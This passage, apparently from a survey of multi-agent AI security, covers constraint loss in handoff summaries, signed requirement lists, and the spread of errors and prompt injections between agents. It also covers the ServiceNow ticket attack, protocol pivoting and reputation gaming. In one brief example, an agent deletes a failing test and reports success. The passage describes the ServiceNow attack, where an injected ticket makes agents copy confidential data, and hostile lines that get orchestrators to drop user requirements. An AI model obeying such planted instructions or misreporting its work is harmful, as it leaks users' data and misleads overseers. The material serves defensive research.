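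Grant chains are safe because no agent may widen a grant, but the same rule prevents an agent further down from recovering a permission that an earlier one left out by mistake. Where one organisation runs the whole team, checking against the original request seems the better default. Chains may still be necessary between organisations, since a customer may not want its agent to show its full instructions to every supplier. The chain in this experiment had a different design from PCM's, and nobody has run PCM on these tasks.

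### Restrictions that vanish from summaries

An agent that hands over a task usually writes a summary, and the next agent sees only that. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied what such summaries preserve. They wrote 36 scenarios from fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. In a typical one, an employee cannot attend a meeting because they are seeing an immigration lawyer, and the conversation includes an instruction not to tell the meeting's coordinator why. Models summarised these conversations, and another model scored how well each fact and restriction survived, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact).

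Without a tight word limit, restrictions scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on average in the three most-tested models. When summaries were limited to 25 words, scores for restrictions fell to between 0.53 and 0.69 across four models, while scores for facts stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. The strongest of the four models had the lowest score for restrictions. Even without an attack, the next agent received a fact with no sign that a restriction had ever applied to it.

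The scores hardly changed when the researchers relabelled the same restrictions as instructions instead of context. This suggests that the models do not simply treat restrictions as background and facts as substance. The researchers do not claim to know the cause.

When a restriction did get through, its wording strongly affected whether the agent revealed the sensitive fact. In a separate test, an agent received the fact with restrictions of different strengths and then wrote something for readers who were not meant to know it. The table shows how many times out of 48 it revealed the fact.

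| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts include only near-exact wording. A second measure that also counted paraphrases gave mostly higher numbers but the same sharp drop after "use discretion". In practice, a restriction has to specify what the agent should not do.

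An even more reliable method was to attach to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to see it. With a correct list, Wang and colleagues recorded no leaks with GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek and four with Qwen. When they reversed the entries, leaks rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no restriction at all, so the format alone gave no protection. The researchers supplied the correct list themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an agent could write one. When they put errors into 5% of the labels, there were two or three leaks in 48, and with errors in 30% there were between 11 and 15.

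The missing information is sometimes a fact that triggers a rule. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had agents check a bank's customers for signs of money laundering and counted how often a relevant fact that one agent had discovered failed to reach the agent that had to decide. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, a pipeline of three agents lost 9 of 16 such facts (56%), and an orchestrator with subagents lost 22 of 26 (85%). A single agent lost none because it did not have to pass them on. With gpt-4.1-mini, the pipeline lost 1 of 30 and the orchestrator with subagents lost 1 of 18.

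The errors went in both directions. In one task, the lost fact was that the customer's company had a hidden owner, and the deciding agent failed to investigate. In another, the lost fact was that the customer's date of birth and nationality did not match those of a politician with the same name, and the deciding agent raised an alarm about an innocent person. A rule of escalating whenever in doubt would therefore have fixed the first error but made the second more common.

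These percentages are rough because the counts are small and the agents handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly. The gap between the two models suggests that a better model writes better summaries. That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose strongest model lost about as much as the others. The word limit probably explains the difference. Li and Wang set none, while Wang and colleagues allowed only 25 words, which may be too few for even a strong model to keep what matters.

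### Keeping a rule in force

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "constraint drift", in which a safety rule gradually stops governing what a team does although nobody has repealed it. Their main example is a team of coding agents. The user's rule "do not delete outside auth" (the folder with the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary. Permission to read a configuration file becomes permission to edit it when one agent delegates to another. A secret key ends up in an internal message. An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success. The final answer may look compliant in all these cases, so checking it alone would miss these problems.

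They propose making each rule a signed record with a version, a scope, an expiry date and a test that software can run, instead of relying on agents to remember the rules. Before any critical action, the software would work out the action's effects and check them against the rules in force. In the coding example, the agent that writes the fix could change files only in the login folder, and the software would block a command to delete a test. If the user added a rule halfway through, an agent still working from an old summary could not act until it had the current rules.

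The guarantee in this position paper rests on three strong assumptions: every critical action passes through the check, the software correctly predicts the action's effects, and each runnable test means the same as the user's original sentence. The last is the most doubtful, since somebody or something has to translate the sentence into a test.

### Signing a list of requirements

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a system of this general kind, including the translation. An orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a list of requirements. Each item has a word-for-word quotation from the request and a condition that software can check. For the relief team, an item might be:

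```
quotation:  "No truck may use the river road."
condition:  not (route = river road)
```

Ordinary software removes any condition from the list whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the list. Two workers each propose part of the plan, and another agent, the merger, combines the parts. The software then checks the signature and tests the final plan against every condition. If the plan breaks a condition, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the system refuses to act.

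The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before running any model. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 1,440 complete runs from request to decision. The tasks were artificial, with two requirements each, so that software could score every decision exactly. They compared the signed lists with ordinary, unchecked structured lists under attacks that changed a requirement on its way to the other agents, planted a false "revision" in a tool's output, or told the merger to treat a requirement as optional.

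Under these attacks, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe decision (one that broke a requirement of the user's) fell from 69.4% with the ordinary lists to 9.0% with the signed ones. Both the signature and the software's checks contributed to this. When an attacker altered the list in transit, a version with the same checks but no signature made unsafe decisions in 79.2% of runs, because the software enforced the forged requirement, while the signed version made none. Against the other two attacks, all of the improvement came from the checks. The software caught 78.7% of bad decisions, compared with 59.0% for a language model given the same information.

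Much of the improvement came from the signed system refusing to act. When someone had tampered with the list, it refused in 97.9% of runs and completed no task correctly. With no attack, it refused in 39.6% of runs and completed 43.8% correctly, the same share as the ordinary lists. For payments or access to buildings, a refusal that a person can sort out is much better than a wrong decision. For the relief team, a refusal might not be better if it kept the water from leaving the warehouse.

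Chen and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. As before, signing stopped all changes in transit. But when nobody attacked them, these models rarely broke a requirement anyway, and the signed lists did slightly worse than the ordinary ones. With signed lists, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 11.1% of runs, against 2.8% with ordinary lists. For gemma-4-12b, the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. The orchestrator sometimes recorded a requirement incorrectly, and the software then enforced the incorrect version.

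### One hostile line before the signature

The next attack targeted the orchestrator's reading of the request. The researchers added one line to the text it received. The line gave a changed version of a requirement, told the orchestrator to leave the requirement out, or claimed that the user had withdrawn it. The orchestrator then wrote a faulty list, and the software signed it. The rule about quotations did not help, because the hostile line was in the text being quoted.

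| Model | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, one hostile line | Harmless requests the proposed gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Unsafe decisions increased in all three models, and every unsafe decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one, and the unsafe decisions disappeared under all the earlier attacks. The weak point is therefore the step where a model turns the user's words into a list, and the signature protects that list whether or not it is correct.

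The last column of the table refers to a gate that Chen and colleagues propose for this step. Before signing, ordinary software looks for sentences in the request that contain words such as "must" and "never", and refuses to sign unless the list covers all of them. It also refuses if the list turns a preference into a requirement. When the researchers applied the gate to their recorded runs, the check for missing sentences was enough to block all 76 unsafe decisions that the hostile line had caused.

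The gate also refused some harmless requests, but this prevented fewer good outcomes than the percentages suggest. Of the 22 it refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in an unsafe decision and 11 had already failed for other reasons, so only four would have gone well. The share of tasks completed correctly fell by 8.3 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and 2.8 with gpt-oss-20b, and did not change with gemma-4-12b.

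The researchers themselves describe the perfect score against the attack as a best case. The hostile lines followed three fixed templates, which the researchers also used to write part of the gate's word list, so an attacker who phrased the line differently might get past the gate. The gate also does not compare the quoted sentence with the condition attached to it. An attacker might therefore succeed by getting the orchestrator to quote the original sentence correctly but attach the wrong condition, such as a spending limit of $5,000 where the sentence says $500.

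All three models are also small. Chen and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, in only 12 tasks, where unsafe decisions with signed lists rose from 8.3% to 75.0%. They tested no flagship model, and a stronger model might well ignore such a crude line. Their specification recommends showing the user any requirement that authorises an irreversible action, and getting it confirmed before signing. They have not tested this step, although it is the only one in the design where the user would check whether the list is right.

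## How errors and hostile instructions spread between agents

When the repair agent falsely reports that a district's pump works, the coordinator takes the district off the list for bottled water. The supply agent, which sees only the new list, sends its trucks elsewhere and reports that every district in need has water. The three messages now agree, although only the first agent made a mistake.

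Errors spread between agents because one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's history. The receiving agent often cannot tell whether a sentence came from a sensor, a careful inference or a guess made two messages earlier.

Mistakes and injected instructions both spread between agents, but they need different defences. A mistake is a false statement, and it spreads when later agents build on it. An injected instruction spreads when agents carry it out or pass it to a teammate, and it need not contain anything false. Fact-checking would not catch "Copy ticket 1 into ticket 2", which is neither true nor false, but a limit on which tickets the agent may read would stop it. Permissions would not stop a repair agent from making a false report about a pump, because reporting on pumps is its job.

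### A model borrowed from epidemics

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or draws a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count. The adoption probability sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.

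The model has two rates. The transmission rate β is the probability that a message from one teammate who holds the claim makes the reader adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim from one round to the next, whether they check it, correct themselves or just forget it. Each agent then follows this rule:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

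The first part covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that do not hold it yet. The product over every agent j whose messages i reads is the probability that none of those messages leads i to adopt the claim. With β = 0.37, an agent that hears the claim from one teammate adopts it with probability 0.37. Hearing it from two raises this to 0.60, and from five to 0.90. In the model these are independent attempts, even if all five teammates are repeating the same original report.

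While few agents hold the claim, the rule simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where s lists all the adoption probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. The claim grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network. Suppose each agent sends a number to everyone who reads its messages, and each reader adds up the numbers it receives and sends on the total. The spectral radius is the factor by which these totals grow per round in the long run. In a full mesh of six agents, each agent receives five numbers, so the radius is 5. A hub that exchanges messages with four workers gets back four times what it sent after two rounds, so the radius is the square root of 4, or 2. In a one-way chain, no numbers remain in circulation after they reach the last agent, so the radius is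 0.

### Six agents in a mesh and six in a chain

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates by planting a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran each topology 20 times. The calculations below extrapolate slightly by applying these rates to teams of six.

For the full mesh, β is 0.37 and δ is 0.025. The criterion predicts growth because 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, far above 0.025. With a starting share of one agent in six, the full equation gives an expected 47% of the team after one round, 80% after two and 95% after three.

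For the one-way chain, β is 0.92 and δ is 0.005. The spectral radius ρ(A) is 0, so β × ρ(A) is also 0 and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet if each agent writes once, the error passes all five links with probability 0.92⁵, or about 0.66, and an average of 4.9 of the six agents adopt it. If the last agent writes the team's answer, that answer has the same 0.66 probability of relying on the error.

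The criterion tests whether an error multiplies, but in a chain a single copy passed along is enough to reach the agent that matters. The criterion also describes the long run, when a chain eventually loses the error. At a recovery rate of 0.005, however, an agent would take 200 rounds on average to drop the claim, and the team will have finished its task long before then.

The measured results for five agents show the same problem:

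| Topology | β | δ | Spectral radius | Growth predicted? | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | Yes | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | Yes | 98% |

The criterion is not much help in teams with feedback either, because in practice it only shows whether the team has a loop. If a message can lead back to its sender, the spectral radius is at least 1. In every undefended team that Xie and colleagues fitted, β was more than twice δ, so any such loop put the team over the threshold.

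The criterion can also predict growth when a false claim spreads little. When Xie and colleagues switched on their own defence, β fell to between 0.04 and 0.07 and δ to about zero. The teams were still over the threshold, but only 4% to 18% of agents had adopted the false claim by the end, because the runs were too short for slow growth to matter. The researchers call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For a team that runs only a few rounds, working through the full equation is more informative.

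The equation closely matched the codeword runs, but fitting only five rounds with two adjustable rates is not a demanding test. It matched logs of real attacks less well.

### Tests on six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then built teams of three or four agents with six popular frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work down a chain, AutoGen and CAMEL put all members in one conversation, and CrewAI and LangGraph use a central manager. The researchers altered one agent's standing instructions to include an outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in LangChain. Several of these teams had a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

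In the two frameworks with a manager, a notice planted in the manager reached the whole team. When the researchers planted it in a worker instead, it reached only 9.7% of the agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A central agent can therefore keep a worker's errors from spreading further, although it spreads its own errors to everyone.

This experiment is weaker evidence about honest mistakes than it looks, because developers use standing instructions to direct an agent, so a notice placed there has much more authority than a mistake in a teammate's message. In a second experiment, closer to the ordinary case, the researchers inserted one false claim into a message and counted how often the finished work relied on it. The finished work rarely relied on a plainly stated claim, except when MetaGPT teams worked on maths problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs.

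The results changed sharply when the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin" to the claim, which then corrupted the finished work in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks. Presenting it as an urgent security fix was about as effective. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same topology, but across both kinds of wording the attacks succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI and nearly always in LangGraph, so topology alone is a poor guide to how vulnerable a team is.

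Agents discard many plainly stated errors, and the strongest results concern claims that someone deliberately made to look official. An honest mistake can look official too, for example when an agent writes that it verified a result even though its tool call failed.

### Tracing each claim's ancestry

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose is a program that sits between the agents and keeps a record of where each claim came from. It handles a message in four steps:

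1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them passes. If a claim contradicts them, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
3. A claim that does neither is uncertain. In the fast mode, the program forwards it with a warning label. In the balanced mode, it checks uncertain claims only when they come from agents with wide influence, such as a manager. In the strict mode, it checks all of them against outside evidence.
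4. If the sender keeps resubmitting a contradicted claim, the program removes it and sends the rest.

The record also links each claim to the claims that support or contradict it. In the relief team, an investigator could trace "every district in need has water" back to the coordinator's list, and from there to an unconfirmed report about a pump.

The researchers compared the three modes with simpler defences on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. In this table, a clean result is finished work that does not rely on the false claim.

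| Defence | Clean result | Clean and usable result | Tokens per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Rules on which agent may follow which | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim tracing, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

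The message filter and the routing rules often kept the falsehood out only by preventing the team from finishing. The main advantage of claim tracing is that it removes one sentence and lets the rest of the work continue. Blocking was essential, because detection without it left only 3.1% of results clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

Xie and colleagues report preventing final spread in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the fast mode's average across three frameworks and three kinds of wording, including plain claims, which seldom spread anyway. The worst single result was 58.3%, for the fast mode on LangGraph against the company-policy wording.

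The checks also need information to compare claims with. The researchers built a knowledge base for their tasks, but the relief team would have nothing comparable for a pump that only the repair agent has visited. The claim would stay uncertain, and the coordinator would have to decide whether to act on it. If the program ever confirms a false claim, later restatements of it will also pass. The checking model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably catch more, but the attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence.

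### What extra layers keep out

Some errors never reach the top of a team because a summary leaves them out. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) calculates what a team gives up for this protection. In the model, workers discover N findings and pass them up through k levels of summaries. A single agent that reads everything itself counts as one level. The top agent reads about N^(1/k) items, so for 400 findings, adding a second level cuts its reading from 400 items to 20.

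Errors have fewer chances to enter the top agent's history when that agent reads fewer items. This matters because the top agent's history lasts for the whole task, so an error in it stays, whereas an error in a worker's history can disappear when that worker finishes.

But true findings get lost as well. Rong He estimates that a summarising step keeps 57% of single findings and that about one brief in sixteen sends a worker off-target. Two levels therefore deliver 0.571 × 0.939, or about 54%, of what a single agent would have kept. Three levels deliver 29% and four deliver 15%. Narrower contexts do not make up the loss, because the same crowding penalty applies to the total number of findings however the team divides them.

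The 57% figure is probably too low for findings that matter. It is the share of 550 single-result searches in which the agent's next turn mentioned the result, and the agent may have been right to ignore some results. No second agent was involved. Wang and colleagues found that even a 25-word summary nearly always preserved the facts. The figure for briefs comes from 1,012 recorded runs, most of them from two frameworks, and Rong He considers the resulting penalty an upper bound.

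This kind of protection also doesn't involve any checking. The summaries in the model drop true and false findings at the same rate, and a claim marked "verified by admin" may well be more likely to survive than an ordinary one. Extra levels suit a task with many minor findings, where the top agent can miss some without much harm, but they are a poor defence against one prominent lie.

### Instructions that travel from agent to agent

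An attacker can steer a team of agents without taking over any of its members. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker intercepts the messages sent to an agent and uses a language model to write malicious instructions that fit the conversation. A reflection step lets the model refine these instructions as it goes. This agent-in-the-middle attack, which MIRROR defends against, worked across several frameworks, communication structures and applications. In 2026, Lun and colleagues tested undefended teams and found them still vulnerable. Signing messages exposes this kind of tampering.

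Message signatures do not help against prompt infection, in which an injected instruction also orders the agent to copy it into its own output. The next agent that reads and obeys the instruction copies it again. The attacker only needs to get the text in front of one agent, because every later message comes from a real agent in the system and would carry a valid signature. In the epidemic model, the transmission rate β now depends on whether agents obey the text, which they can do without believing anything false.

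Restricting what agents can send each other should help. If the repair agent can answer only "working" or "broken" for each pump, an infected repair agent can still give the wrong answer, but it can't pass on the attacker's text. The restriction also prevents it from reporting other problems, such as a burst main on Mill Lane.

Planted instructions are already common enough on the web for such an attack to start there. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google's scans of public web pages showed a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction and steps for an agent to follow. Many other planted instructions were jokes or harmless requests, and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated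 campaign. These counts of planted text don't show how many agents obeyed it.

### The ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and request help with a task. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how someone with very few permissions could exploit this feature.

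Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user opened a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one or, if it could not, to find another agent that could. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could read tickets but not change them, so the system brought in a second agent that could. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

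ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack worked even though the attacker lacked permission, because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task. This is the confused deputy problem again, with one agent recruiting another as the deputy. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give a user administrator rights.

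According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* found the feature still on by default in early 2026. The product is designed for agents to call on each other, and customers can change the settings, so ServiceNow has a point. But Now Assist put agents in the same team and made them discoverable by default, often without the customer noticing. Costello argues that customers should have to switch the feature on.

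AppOmni sells a tool that monitors for this behaviour, so it has an interest in the problem, but its main recommendations do not require the tool. Customers can require a person's approval before agents change records or send email, which gives that person a chance to stop the copying. They can also put agents that read outside text in a separate team from agents with wide powers, which limits the damage to what the agents in the first team can do.

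### Is "protocol pivoting" a new kind of attack?

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin drew attention to what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, an attack that enters through one agent protocol and uses the trust it gains there to act through another. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) had introduced the term in May. Mohiuddin's draft for the IETF, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), sets out four steps:

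1. A planted instruction reaches an agent that uses MCP tools.
2. The agent calls a tool that contacts an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

The draft gives no live example of the whole sequence, and the October findings concern a narrower problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed a server-side request forgery flaw. An MCP server with this flaw fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads, so whoever steers the agent can reach internal systems through the server. Google's case had a severity rating of 8.0 out of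 10. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He seems right about how the attack begins. The October fixes are not evidence of anything newer, since they addressed request forgery, a long-known flaw in web software that each organisation could repair in its own server. Google, for instance, added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses. The five cases support Mohiuddin's prediction in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, but they do not show an attacker crossing from MCP to A2A.

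The term is still useful as a warning to designers that checks confined to one protocol would miss instructions that arrive through another. For example, an A2A agent may correctly verify that a request came from a trusted agent but have no way to know that the trusted agent took the request from a web page it had fetched through MCP.

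## Deciding how far to trust another agent

An A2A agent may be able to confirm that a request came from a trusted partner, but somebody first has to decide which partners deserve trust, and how much. The relief team's coordinator cannot send a person to every pump the repair agent reports on, so for most reports it has to rely on an estimate of how the repair agent will behave.

Trust here means an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the next dealing with an agent will go well. The receiver can base this estimate on its own past dealings with the agent, others' reports about the agent, and checks that do not depend on the agent's word, such as a pressure sensor reading or the independent log records in Ghosh's evidence-carrying messages. It should keep a separate estimate for each kind of task, since a repair agent that is reliable about pumps may know little about roads.

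### Counting good and bad outcomes

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple way to turn experience into a number in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). After r good outcomes and s bad ones, trust is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

One agent's trust in another can be calculated as (good outcomes + 1) / (total outcomes + 2). An agent with no record starts at 1/2. One good outcome raises its score to 2/3, and eight good outcomes with no bad ones raise it to 0.9. The added 1 and 2 prevent a single lucky result from producing complete trust. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, on the starting assumption that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

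The receiver should store r and s as well as the result. A stranger and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes both score 0.5, but the receiver knows far more about the second. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.29 for the stranger and 0.05 for the other agent.

The formula responds slowly to change. Suppose the repair agent makes 40 correct reports, then someone takes it over and the next five are false. Its trust score is still 41/47, or 0.87. The score would fall below 0.5 only after 41 false reports in a row.

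The usual remedy is forgetting. Before adding each new outcome, the receiver multiplies both r and s by a discount λ, such as 0.8, so that recent outcomes count for more. The same history then looks like this:

| False reports after 40 correct ones | Trust with full memory | Trust with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Forgetting also limits how much the receiver can trust a reliable agent. In the top row, the repair agent had a perfect record at that point, but the discount held its trust to 0.86. With λ = 0.8, the discounted outcomes can add up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, so the receiver judges as if it had seen at most five outcomes.

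The receiver's memory is equivalent to M = 1/(1 − λ) outcomes, and its trust in a flawless agent levels off at (M + 1)/(M + 2). If that agent then produces only bad outcomes, the receiver's trust after n of them is (1 + Mλⁿ)/(M + 2), which falls below 0.5 once λⁿ is less than one half.

| Discount λ | Memory M | Highest possible trust | Trust after one failure | Failures in a row to fall below 0.5 |
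|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 35 |

With a short memory, the coordinator reacts quickly but overreacts to accidents. If it deals only with agents above 0.8, then with λ = 0.8 it drops a reliable agent after one honest mistake, and the agent needs five good outcomes to get back above 0.8. The agent may have no way to earn them while nobody deals with it. No value of λ avoids this trade-off. A short memory makes sense where one bad message does great harm and replacements are easy to find, while a long memory makes sense where good partners are scarce.

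All of this assumes that the receiver learns how each dealing turned out. The coordinator may not discover that a pump is broken until residents complain that evening, and the repair agent keeps its high score until then. The record can also become unreliable as soon as an operator replaces the model behind an agent, because the old outcomes came from a different model.

### Learning from other agents' experience

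A coordinator that has never dealt with the neighbouring agency's supply agent can ask other agents about it. If one of them reports 20 good outcomes and the coordinator gives that report half weight, it adds 10 to r, and its trust in the supply agent rises from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92. But the right weight depends on how far the coordinator trusts the reporter, which may itself depend on other agents' reports.

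EigenTrust resolves this circle by calculating all the scores together. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from each other and some of the files are fakes (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). Each agent i subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total for all its partners, so that it has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. Call the share that goes to j cᵢⱼ. The network repeats this calculation until the scores stop changing:

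tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

Agent j's score tⱼ is therefore the trust it receives from others, weighted by each giver's own score. The last term reserves a fixed share a of all trust for a few agents that the designers trust from the start, such as the network's founders, and pⱼ is j's portion of that share.

In an example with three honest agents, A is the only founder and a = 0.2. A gives B three quarters of its trust and C one quarter, B gives all of its trust to A, and C splits its trust equally between A and B. The scores settle at 0.53 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.11 for C. If an attacker then adds two agents, X and Y, that praise only each other, both score zero however many good dealings they invent, because no honest agent trusts them.

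The protection weakens as soon as one honest agent makes a mistake. If X tricks C into giving it the half that used to go to B, X rises to 0.10 and Y to 0.08. Together they hold twice as much trust as C, because they keep passing the trust X gets from C back and forth. Without the founders' share, X and Y would eventually absorb all the trust in the network, since they would receive trust from others and never give any back. So EigenTrust depends heavily on the choice of founders, and an attacker who takes over A controls much of everyone's score.

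The scores add up to one across the network, so B's 0.36 shows how it compares with the other agents, not a 36% chance that it will behave well. And because negative results become zero, C rates an agent that has cheated it ten times the same as one it has never met.

### How agents can game a reputation

A program can create new identities much more easily than a person can. John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that unless a central authority vouches for identities, one attacker can nearly always pose as many. Suppose the coordinator has seen an agent fail five times and never succeed, so its trust in the agent is 1/7, or 0.14. Twenty fake identities then report ten good outcomes each. If the coordinator counts these reports in full, its trust rises to 0.97. If it gives strangers' reports half weight, its trust still rises to 0.94.

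An agent has to give very little weight to praise from strangers until someone reliable vouches for them, as in EigenTrust, but then their honest warnings also get very little weight. A registry that ties each agent to a known person or company addresses fake identities more directly, but someone has to run it and pay for the checks, and agents lose their anonymity. Agents that receive reports can also require proof that a reported transaction took place. This stops invented transactions, but two accomplices can still carry out a series of tiny real ones.

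An agent with a bad record can also escape it by taking a new identity. With 5 good outcomes and 20 bad ones, its trust is 0.22, and a new identity puts it back at 0.5. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem, for which the usual defence is to treat all newcomers badly until they prove themselves. If the coordinator changes the formula to (r + 1)/(r + s + 5), a newcomer starts at 0.2, the same score the agent's old record now gives it, so the agent gains nothing by switching. But an honest newcomer now needs 15 good outcomes to reach 0.8, instead of three. A relief team that takes in a second supply agent at one o'clock cannot wait that long. Requiring a deposit that agents lose for misconduct would be quicker, though it favours agents with rich owners.

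The hardest case is an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. For example, it handles 40 refunds of $5 correctly, reaches a trust score of 0.98, and then steals the first $5,000 it handles. Forgetting old outcomes does not help, because the theft is the first bad outcome. Weighting past outcomes by their value makes the attack harder, because the agent must complete more or larger transactions honestly to earn the same trust. Comparing trust with the receiver's possible loss also helps. Even if 0.98 were the true probability of honesty, a deal that earns $20 and risks $5,000 would lose about $80 on average. Large payments therefore need a cap or a second check whatever the agent's score, although this delays honest agents too.

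### Checking whether a car can be where it says

Reputation depends on repeated dealings, but two cars at a junction may exchange messages for only a few seconds. Some cars, including recent versions of the Volkswagen Golf, broadcast their position, speed and heading to nearby vehicles up to ten times a second. They sign these messages digitally, but signed messages can still be false. A car with a faulty satellite receiver signs and sends the wrong position, and an owner who tampers with the radio unit could report a stationary car in an empty lane to make the traffic behind brake.

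A receiver can test the content against physics instead:

- Range: if the radio carries a few hundred metres, a message that arrives directly from a car claiming to be three kilometres away must be false.
- Movement: at 30 metres per second, a car moves three metres between messages. A jump of 250 metres in a tenth of a second would mean a speed of 2,500 metres per second.
- Sudden appearance: a real car usually comes into radio range at a distance, so a first message from 20 metres ahead is suspicious.
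- Agreement with other evidence: the position should not be inside a building or overlap another car, and the receiver's own camera or radar may show that the lane is empty.

Each check misses some false reports. A car that always reports itself 100 metres ahead of its true position appears to move at a believable speed and stay within range, so only the last two checks could expose it. In *VeReMi* (2018), Rens van der Heijden, Thomas Lukaseder and Frank Kargl compared several simple detectors on simulated traffic. They found that the range and speed checks catch different attacks, and suggested combining detectors.

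False alarms limit how strict the checks can be. With 50 cars nearby, a receiver gets up to 500 messages a second. At that rate, a check that wrongly flagged one honest message in a thousand would raise a false alarm every two seconds. The receiver can wait for several failures from the same car before ignoring it, but an attacker could cause an emergency stop in that time. Waiting also protects honest cars less than the one-in-a-thousand rate suggests, because honest errors come in runs. For example, a car between tall buildings may report a wrong position along a whole street.

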